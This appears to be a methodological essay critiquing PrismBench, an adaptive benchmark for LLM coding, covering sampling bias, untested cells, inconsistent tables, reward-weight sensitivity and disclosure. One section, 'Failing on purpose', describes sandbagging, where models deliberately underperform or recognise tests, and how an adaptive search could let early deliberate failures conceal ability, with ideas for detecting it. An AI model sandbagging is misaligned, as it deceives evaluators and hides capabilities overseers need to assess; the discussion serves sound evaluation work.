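*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that this kind of underestimate is common. For a fixed number of runs, every cell's average is biased low or at best unbiased if two conditions hold. First, a better average in a cell must never make the search less likely to test that cell, all else being equal. Second, when the search passes over a cell, that cell's results must not affect which other cell it picks.

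In the smallest example, the search tests two cells once each and gives a third run to the better one, or to the first cell if they tie. If both true rates are 50%, the expected average in each cell is about 44%.

Another simulation used a more careful search that allows for uncertainty, with three options of different quality. The bias in the estimate for the best option soon disappeared, but the other two options stayed underestimated. A capability map built this way would exaggerate the difference between strong and weak cells.

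Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, showed that the bias can also go the other way. They called the title of the earlier paper misleading for practitioners, because its result applies to a cell and a number of runs that the evaluator fixes in advance. For a single cell, they give the formula

bias = −Cov(average, N) / E[N]

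where N is the number of runs in the cell, E[N] is its expected value, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when high averages tend to go with many runs. In the example with a second run only after a success, the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of runs is 1.5, so the bias is −12.5 percentage points.

Stopping rules often inflate measured success rates. If an evaluator tests a cell until the first success, a true success rate of 50% is measured as 69% on average. Reporting only the highest-scoring cell also gives too high a figure, because its score is probably partly due to luck.

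The table shows the usual direction of the error in the success rate when only one decision depends on the results. The signs reverse when the search looks for failures, because the same theorem then applies to failure rates.

| Decision that depends on the results | Search for successes | Search for failures |
|---|---|---|
| Which cell to test next | Too low | Too high |
| When to stop | Too high | Too low |
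| Which cell to report | Too high | Too low |

PrismBench lets all of these decisions depend on the results, so the theory does not give the direction of the overall error. The theorem by Nie and colleagues does not strictly apply to PrismBench, because a result in one cell changes the values of the cells above it.

Reporting the worst cells can greatly understate the model's success rate in them. Suppose ten cells all have a true success rate of 50% and the search tests each twice. The model has a 94% chance of failing both runs in at least one cell, and the lowest observed rate averages 3%. With 20 runs per cell, the lowest rate would still average about 33%.

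When an evaluator selects a cell because the model failed there, new runs in that cell can correct the selection bias. PrismBench's final phase does this by posing five variations of the task at each weak node. A model with a true success rate of 50% would fail all five only 3% of the time. These five results give a fair estimate if the evaluator reports them separately from the failures that led to the selection, but the published tables combine the two.

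### Why no single average fixes both problems

Shin and colleagues also prove that the expected number of successes in a cell equals its true rate times the expected number of runs. In the example where a cell gets a second run only after a success, the expected totals are 0.75 successes and 1.5 runs, which gives a rate of 50%. Adding up successes and runs over many cells with the same true rate therefore removes the stopping bias.

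However, if the cells have different true rates, pooling the runs across cells gives more weight to the cells the search visited most. Averaging the cell rates avoids that but brings back the stopping bias.

One solution is to use only the first run in each cell for the map. The search selects that run before it has any results from the cell, so luck in the cell cannot influence the selection. This discards the data from later runs, but the evaluator can keep more data by testing every selected cell a fixed number of times, say three, and using only those runs for the map. Further runs can still guide the search. Nie and colleagues compare a similar approach, which holds back independent data, with a statistical correction that accounts for the selection rule.

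PrismBench's success rate counts each node as solved or unsolved, but the article doesn't specify which visit decides this when a node is run more than once. For a node with a true success rate of 50% and two visits, the expected measured rate is 50% if the last visit decides and 75% if one success is enough. According to Majdinasab and colleagues, the search may return to a node up to five times when its children keep earning low rewards. If one success is enough, a node with the same true rate would be marked as solved 98% of the time after six runs.

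### Cells without tests

PrismBench has 5,115 possible cells, and GPT-4o's tree has about 220 nodes, so at least 95% of the map is empty. That is unavoidable with this budget, but it distorts the map when a table or chart presents an empty cell as a test result.

The article's charts of concept pairs show a success rate of 0.00 both for pairs the model failed and for pairs the search never visited. GPT-4o-mini has four pairs at 0.00. The search visited one of them, dynamic programming with error handling, 17 times on average, so that zero reflects real failures. It never visited the other three, which include algorithms with searching.

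Visit counts can also overstate how often a cell was tested. In the published tree for GPT-4o, the cell for loops at the very easy level has 138 visits, and the nine cells that combine loops with one other concept at that level also total 138. The counts for conditionals match in the same way, at 115. A cell's visit count therefore appears to include runs in the cells below it. A reader who took 138 as the number of trials would expect a margin of error of at most about 8 percentage points, but the cell's own success rate might be based on a single trial. One success in one trial is compatible with any true rate from 2.5% to 100%, at 95% confidence.

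Too few tests can also make a model look strong. In the article's table of failure rates by concept, Scout fails 56% of hard and very hard tasks on average across the ten concepts, compared with 67% for GPT-4o. Majdinasab and colleagues attribute Scout's lower rate to the small number of nodes it reached deep in the tree, about five per run at the very hard level.

The published margins of error do not show how uncertain the success rates are. On very hard tasks, Scout's success rate has a margin of 1 percentage point, while GPT-4o's has a margin of 8 points even though GPT-4o has about 17 times as many nodes. With five tasks in a run, a single task changes Scout's rate by 20 points, so its 1-point margin is hard to explain. A margin based on the number of tasks would be over 20 points, even with all three runs combined.

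The charts' total of about 235 nodes for Scout is also puzzling. A run on Scout took 480 queries, and every tested node needs at least three, so that run can have tested at most 160 nodes. The charts may include nodes that the search created but never tested, or the figures may come from different runs. PrismBench's formula gives a node a score of 0 unless the model has solved its task, so any untested nodes in the count would lower the success rate.

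Majdinasab and colleagues also weight success rates by the number of visits to correct for Scout's low coverage. Scout does worse than the other top models on this measure. The weighting stops a few successes from looking like broad ability, but it combines performance and coverage in one number, so a low value can mean either that the model failed or that the search rarely visited the area being scored.

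The paper concludes that Scout cannot sustain its problem-solving at higher difficulty. But Scout solved a larger share of medium tasks than GPT-4o did, so its medium results don't explain why the search went no further. Penalties for extra attempts may have lowered its rewards, and these penalties affect which branches the search grows. About five very hard tasks per run are too few to show either strength or weakness.

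The simplest remedy is to leave untested cells blank and print the number of trials next to every rate. An evaluator can also fill gaps with predictions from related cells, but should mark them differently from measured results.

### Measures that can mean opposite things

The article interprets the number of nodes in two opposite ways. In its metric definitions, a high node count for a concept or difficulty level is a sign that the model struggled there, so the search had to isolate the problem. In its results for the mapping phase, a higher count is a sign of broader exploration and fewer failures.

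A branch grows after good results in the mapping phase and after bad results in challenge discovery, so the total node count over all phases has no consistent meaning. GPT-4o's tree has 87 very hard nodes and Llama 3.1 8B's has 8. If more nodes meant that a model had more difficulty, Llama would be better at very hard tasks, but it solved 7% of them and GPT-4o solved 29%.

The node counts are also uncertain. The article gives Llama 3.1 8B about 60 nodes at the end of the mapping phase, but its chart of the complete tree adds up to only 43. Evaluators who use node counts should report them by phase and record whether a success or a failure led to each new node.

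GPT-4o's results on easy tasks contain a larger contradiction. The table of failure rates by concept marks all ten concepts as mastered at the two easiest levels, which means a failure rate below 1%. But the table of results by difficulty gives success rates of 83% and 73% at the same levels. At those rates, GPT-4o left about 12 tasks unsolved across the 51 nodes at these levels.

The concept table may count failed tests instead of failed tasks, but this is unlikely to be a full explanation. If a quarter of the tasks fail and each failed solution misses only one test in ten, 2.5% of the tests still fail.

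More plausibly, the concept table uses only some of the nodes and counts empty cells as zero failures. Many of its figures are identical. At the medium level, GPT-4o has a failure rate of exactly 75% on five concepts and below 1% on the other five. Llama 3.1 405B has a rate of 85% on nine concepts, and GPT-4o-mini has 53% on nine. The figures would repeat like this if they came from a small set of tasks that each combined several concepts.

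The set may consist of nodes from the later phases, which search for failures. GPT-4o might have had no easy nodes there, and a program that starts every failure count at zero would then mark those concepts as mastered. This would also explain why the non-zero medium rates are worse than those in the difficulty table, where GPT-4o fails 58% of medium tasks and Llama 3.1 405B fails 61%.

This remains a guess. The caption of the concept table refers to the difficulty table for margins of error, which suggests that both describe the same data. Checking the released code and logs could settle the question. Until then, the mastery marks are weak evidence that GPT-4o can reliably solve easy tasks, and the difficulty table is the safer source because we know which nodes it includes.

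### Failing on purpose

All the distortions so far can occur when the tested model does its best. A model may also hold back, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In experiments that gave language models a reason to score badly, some did. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which would let them behave differently than in ordinary use. PrismBench's results give no sign that any of its eight models held back, but PrismBench was not designed to detect sandbagging.

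Deliberate failure can hide more of a model's ability in an adaptive test than in a fixed one. If a model can solve 60% of the 200 tasks in a fixed test, deliberately failing ten of those lowers its score to 55%. In PrismBench's mapping phase, a model that fails the ten starting tasks gets low node values everywhere, so no branch grows. The values stay the same as long as the model keeps failing, which looks like a settled result and can end the phase. Harder tasks that the model could have solved may never appear.

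The later phases may not correct this. Challenge discovery extends failing branches, but a few more failures there would seem to confirm that the model is weak. To hide its ability, the model still has to keep failing, which is harder if the search returns to the same skill in different forms.

A computerized adaptive test is less vulnerable to a few early failures. They lower the ability estimate and lead to easier questions, but later correct answers raise the estimate again. With a growth threshold, a branch's score cannot recover once the search stops visiting that branch.

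One warning sign is a model that fails easy tasks but solves much harder ones. In the one-parameter model introduced earlier, a model whose ability is three units above a task's difficulty fails it about 5% of the time. If the runs were independent, three such failures in a row would happen about once in 10,000 cases. The cause could be harmless, such as a missing library or a broken task. If the search stops after the easy failures, it never finds the successes on harder tasks that would make those failures look suspicious.

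An evaluator can reserve part of the budget for hard cells and test them regardless of earlier results. This protects the map against early failures, whether they come from bad luck, a faulty sandbox or deliberate underperformance. If a model can solve 30% of the tasks in those cells, the probability of it failing 20 independent tasks by chance alone is less than 0.1%.

Reserved tasks don't help if the model deliberately fails them as well. The evaluator then needs evidence from outside the search, for example from giving the same tasks with different instructions or in a form that resembles ordinary work, and comparing the results. A large improvement shows that the original test understated the model's ability, but it doesn't show why. No improvement is weaker evidence, since the model may have held back under every condition. When the purpose is to rule out a dangerous ability, a small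 search tree full of early failures should count as an incomplete test.

### What the defence of comparability covers

Adaptive tests can give different models different tasks. Majdinasab and colleagues list this as a weakness of earlier methods, in which an accidental failure can send a model down another path. Their main answer is to give every model the same cells, rules and rewards.

Using the same rules for different models supports a limited comparison of their performance under PrismBench, but it doesn't make the tasks sampled for each model equal. GPT-4o and Scout were evaluated under the same rules, yet their pooled success rates differ by 13 points, while their averages over the five levels differ by one point. The same rules can therefore produce different errors for different models.

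The fixed task designer makes comparisons within a cell fairer, but it doesn't control how often each model reaches that cell. The article also contradicts itself about how GPT-4o-mini was evaluated. Its discussion of limitations makes an exception for that model to reduce bias, but its table of settings lists GPT-4o-mini as its own task designer.

The published query counts leave little room for another answer, that the search revisits surprising results with new tasks. In GPT-4o's tree, about 95 nodes were solved and 125 were not. A solved node takes at least three queries and a failed one takes seven, so running each node once would take at least 1,160 queries, and the published total is 1,153. The same calculation for GPT-OSS-20b gives 1,369 queries, against a published 1,363. If the node counts are right, most nodes had only one run.

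Revisits also cause the stopping bias described above if they depend on the results. Repeating only failures corrects some unlucky failures but no lucky successes. Repeating a random sample of all nodes would avoid this.

Majdinasab and colleagues run the benchmark three times for each model and average the results. This reduces random differences between runs and gives some idea of their size, but it doesn't remove an error that occurs in every run. If a stopping rule turns a true rate of 50% into an expected 37.5%, the average of three runs is also expected to be 37.5%, and the runs may agree closely.

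A fairer comparison would use only the cells where both models were tested and weight those cells equally. The published averages don't show how many cells two models share. At the very hard level, GPT-4o and Scout can share at most about five cells per run, too few to tell which model is better.

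## Testing a reward before relying on it

The results of an adaptive evaluation cannot show how accurate its capability map is, because nobody knows the tested model's real success rate in each cell. An evaluator can first run the search on simulated models and compare the resulting maps with the success rates they chose for those models.

A simulated model is a table that gives, for each cell, the probability that a run ends in a first-try success, a success after repairs, a success through the fixer, or a failure. The test has four steps.

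1. *Invent several models.* One could get steadily worse with difficulty, one could be weak at a single concept, and one could handle every concept alone but fail at combinations.
2. *Connect them to the search.* The program replaces each run with a random draw from the table. The code for rewards, node values, selection and stopping stays the same.
3. *Repeat the search.* About 1,000 searches per simulated model are enough, and they use no queries.
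4. *Compare each map with the table.* The evaluator records the average measured rate in each cell, the typical error, and the number of queries that real runs would have taken.

It helps to include two models that have the same success rates but need the fixer at different rates, since a fair map should show them as equal. It also helps to include a model that fails everything. If it earns more reward than a model that solves everything, the code has a wrong sign, an error that PrismBench's published formula does not rule out.

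### A case with four cells

In the simplest cases, we can work out the averages exactly, without a simulation. Suppose a model has these chances in four cells.

| Cell | Solved at the first try | Solved through the fixer | Unsolved | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, very easy | 80% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Recursion, very easy | 30% | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| Functions, very hard | 40% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
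| Recursion, very hard | 10% | 10% | 80% | 20% |

With the illustrative values, the three outcomes earn 5, −3 and −10 at the very easy level and 25, 17 and −10 at the very hard level. The search follows a crude version of PrismBench's growth rule. It runs every cell once, then runs a cell twice more if its first run earned a positive reward. The map shows the share of solved runs in each cell.

This rule lowers the measured rates, as in the earlier example of retesting only after a success. The cell for very hard functions averages 33% instead of 50% because its rate stays at 0% half the time and averages 67% the other half.

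The next table gives these averages for several versions of the reward. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error across the four cells. The query counts use PrismBench's figures of three queries for a first-try success and seven for a run that reaches the fixer.

| Version | Functions, very easy | Recursion, very easy | Functions, very hard | Recursion, very hard | Queries | Typical error |
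|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 90% | 70% | 50% | 20% | | |
| Full reward | 85% | 64% | 33% | 9% | 39 | 36 points |
| No fixer penalty | 84% | 56% | 33% | 9% | 45 | 36 points |
| No difficulty weights | 85% | 64% | 37% | 15% | 37 | 38 points |
| Reward of 1 for any success | 84% | 56% | 33% | 9% | 45 | 36 points |
| Uniform, two runs per cell | 90% | 70% | 50% | 20% | 43 | 30 points |

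The full reward's typical error would stay at about 32 points even with unlimited follow-up runs, because a cell that fails its first run never gets another. Uniform sampling keeps improving with more runs and reaches a typical error of 10 points at 18 runs per cell.

A search that also explores at random, as PrismBench's does, would return to some of the failed cells and do better than this one. But even a perfect allocation of the same number of runs across these four cells would lower the average squared error by only 3% compared with uniform sampling. An adaptive search can help more when many cells have success rates close to 0% or 100%, or when results in one cell help predict results in another.

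### Removing terms and comparing baselines

The table includes two removal tests, in which the evaluator deletes one term from the reward and reruns the search. Without the fixer penalty, a very easy task solved through the fixer earns 2 instead of −3, so the search returns to that cell. Without the difficulty weights, the same outcome earns −3 at the very hard level too, and the search returns to very hard cells less often. Removing any of the other three penalties changes nothing here, so there is no reason in this case to keep them.

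The test also includes two baselines. The first rewards every success equally, to check whether the composite reward guides the search better than the plain success rate. Here the typical error is the same for both, but the composite reward uses fewer queries. The second baseline samples uniformly, to check whether the search helps at all. With one run dropped from a random cell, uniform sampling takes 38 queries, about as many as the full reward, and its typical error is still only 33 points.

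The comparison has to give each method the same budget and use a measure that fits the evaluation's purpose. For a search for weaknesses, the evaluator could count the different kinds of confirmed failure per 100 queries. For a ranking, the evaluator could count the pairs of simulated models placed in the right order. Uniform sampling might find fewer kinds of failure than another method and still give the best map of the model's capabilities.

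In their results section, Majdinasab and colleagues report no runs with different penalty weights, no ablation and no comparison with uniform sampling. They write that PrismBench "significantly lowers the sampling requirements" of a comprehensive evaluation, but showing this would require a comparison with a baseline that uses the same number of samples.

### Changing one weight, then all of them

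An evaluator should also check whether the conclusions depend on the penalty weights. The usual first step is to halve and double each weight while leaving the others unchanged. In the four-cell case, none of these eight changes affects the search. With every change, a very easy task solved through the fixer still earns a negative reward, and a very hard one still earns a positive reward.

Changing one weight at a time makes the reward look more robust than it is. If the evaluator halves the fixer penalty and the attempt penalty together, a very easy task solved through the fixer earns 5 − 1.5 − 2.5 = 1. The search then returns to those cells, and the average measured rate for very easy recursion falls from 64% to 56%. Three possible values for each of the four penalties give 81 combinations. The search changes in nine of them, and changing one weight at a time finds none of those nine.

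Although the true rate is 70% in all 81 combinations, an evaluator who marks every cell below 60% as a weak spot would, on average, mark very easy recursion in those nine and not in the other 72.

The ranking of models can also change. Suppose a second model has the same success rate in every cell but never needs the fixer. With the published penalties, the first model averages 47.8% over the four cells and the second averages 45.7%. The model that needs more help ranks higher because the penalty keeps the search from returning to cells where a single success counts as 100%. In the nine combinations where the search returns to those cells, the two models tie.

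The base score and the difficulty weights should be checked together. Doubling the base score has the same effect on this search as halving all four penalties, because the search depends only on whether a reward is positive.

### Stated weights and real influence

Readers tend to take a weight as a measure of importance, a habit that Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, in *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, describe as customary for composite indicators, which combine several statistics into one score. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, propose measuring a component's importance by its *correlation ratio* instead:

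influence of x = Var(E[R | x]) / Var(R)

Here R is the overall score and E[R | x] is its average for a given value of the component x. The ratio is the share of the variation in R that is predictable from x alone. The next table gives this ratio for the four penalties, using the full reward and the same number of runs in each of the four cells.

| Penalty | Stated weight | Influence on the reward |
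|---|---|---|
| Test failures | 2 | 60% |
| Execution errors | 3 | 0% |
| Extra attempts | 1 | 52% |
| Fixer | 5 | 52% |

Execution errors have the second-highest weight but no influence, because this model's programs never crash, and a component that doesn't vary can't affect how the scores differ. Extra attempts and the fixer have different weights but the same influence, because every run here that needs one also needs the other. Test failures have the most influence because they coincide with losing the success reward, which is worth much more than 2 points. The shares add up to more than 100% because the components overlap.

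Paruolo and colleagues examined five composite indicators, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. A component's stated importance often differed greatly from its measured influence. New weights often couldn't fix this, because the components were too strongly correlated for any weights to produce the intended importance. An evaluator who wanted attempts to matter half as much as the fixer in the four-cell case would face the same problem.

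A correlation ratio measures how strongly the reward is associated with a factor, but a removal test is still needed to show how that factor's reward term affects the search. Test failures have the highest ratio in the table, yet removing their penalty leaves the search unchanged because failed runs earn a negative reward with or without it.

A large weight can also have little influence when it applies to a rare event. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,000 tasks in planning and supporting English lessons. Each task has a list of criteria worth between −10 and 10 points, and the negative ones cover faults such as cultural insensitivity and privacy violations. Edgell and colleagues acknowledge that these faults are too rare to show up properly in the overall score. For example, suppose a fault costs 10 points on a task with 50 available, and a model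 commits it in one task out of 50. Its overall score falls by only 0.4 percentage points, although a school might reject the model for that fault alone. Reporting the number of serious faults separately avoids the problem.

### Publishing several scorings side by side

The same benchmark is a good example of how to report sensitivity. Edgell and colleagues publish four scorings side by side: one for all tasks, one for the 267 tasks on which each of the top three models scored below 80%, one that penalizes long answers, and one for the 504 tasks whose criteria practitioners had reviewed. The table shows the top four models.

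| Model | All tasks | Hard tasks | Adjusted for length | Reviewed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5 | 73.4 | 84.0 | 87.3 |
| GPT 5.4 | 84.1 | 71.6 | 80.9 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4 | 69.9 | 83.7 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7 | 68.5 | 81.7 | 82.1 |

The nine models rank in the same order on all tasks, hard tasks and reviewed tasks. Adjusting for length moves GPT 5.4 from second place to fourth, but the rank correlation with the main scoring (Kendall's τ) is still 0.89 because only two of the 36 pairs of models change order. The full table is more useful than the coefficient, which can be high even when the one change that matters to someone choosing between the top models has occurred. All four scorings use the same points for individual criteria, so comparing them doesn't test those weights.

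Li and colleagues write that their robustness analyses demonstrate the stability of their findings on CrypFormBench, the benchmark on cryptographic schemes whose weights came up earlier. One finding is that most of the nine models explain and complete formal descriptions well but struggle to write, translate and correct them. Such a pattern can hold even when a change of weights reorders the models, so evaluators should report the stability of the ranking separately and list the weights they tried.

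Both benchmarks use fixed tasks, so the evaluator can calculate a new score from answers already collected. In an adaptive evaluation, rescoring old runs shows how their rewards would change, but not which cells the search would have visited with the new weights. Finding that out requires a new search, on simulated or real models.

### Repeat runs and costs

Simulations take little compute, but they assume that a cell has one fixed success rate and that runs are independent. Real tasks in a cell differ in difficulty, and a faulty task designer can affect many tasks at once. The most important comparisons therefore need to be run on real models as well.

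A PrismBench node takes between 3 and 38 queries, and a complete run costs between $8 and $24, depending on the model. A full set of tests could include the complete reward, five versions with one term removed (the difficulty weights or one of the four penalties), and the two baselines. Testing each three times would take 24 runs, which would cost about $480 and take 16 hours for GPT-4o. Doing this for all eight models would cost about $2,760, compared with $345 for the published experiments. Testing all 81 combinations of penalties three times on GPT-4o alone would cost about $4,900, so that check is better left to simulations.

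Three runs of each version may be too few. Suppose a model's overall score has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between runs. The difference between two versions then has a margin of error, at 95% confidence, of about 9 points with three runs per version and about 4 points with ten. An evaluator with a limited budget would learn more from ten runs of the two or three versions that differed most in simulation than from three runs of all eight.

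When tasks differ a lot, adding new ones is more useful than repeating the same ones. Edgell and colleagues ran each task three times and found that differences between tasks accounted for 85% to 92% of the variance behind their margins of error. Unlimited repeats would therefore have narrowed those margins by only 4% to 8%.

Majdinasab and colleagues also describe a cheaper mode, which reuses tasks from earlier runs and skips the analysis of solutions and errors. They estimate that it lowers the maximum per node from 38 queries to 15 and the cost by up to half. Based on their own count of the steps, the worst-case saving appears smaller. The 38 queries consist of five visits of seven queries each plus three analysis queries, so removing the task designer's query from each visit and the three analysis queries leaves 30. Reusing tasks also helps with these tests, because two versions of the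 reward can be compared on the same tasks. However, the reused tasks may end up in the training data of later models.

Part of the budget should go to a fixed set of tasks that every model attempts, whatever the search finds. Four tasks in each of PrismBench's 50 single-concept cells would take about 1,200 queries, roughly as many as the full run on GPT-4o. Each difficulty level would have 40 tasks and a margin of error of at most about 15 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a large distortion in the adaptive results but not a small one.

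### What to disclose

A report on an adaptive evaluation should include:

- **The complete reward:** every weight, including the base score and the difficulty weights, with the sign of each term, any rescaling, and the calculated reward for one solved and one failed run.
- **The number of runs in each cell:** counted separately for each phase and without runs in the cells below, with untested cells left blank.
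- **The raw outcome of every attempt:** the numbers of passed tests, test failures and execution errors, and whether the fixer changed the program or the tests.
- **The results on a fixed task set:** shown next to the adaptive results for the same models and difficulty levels.
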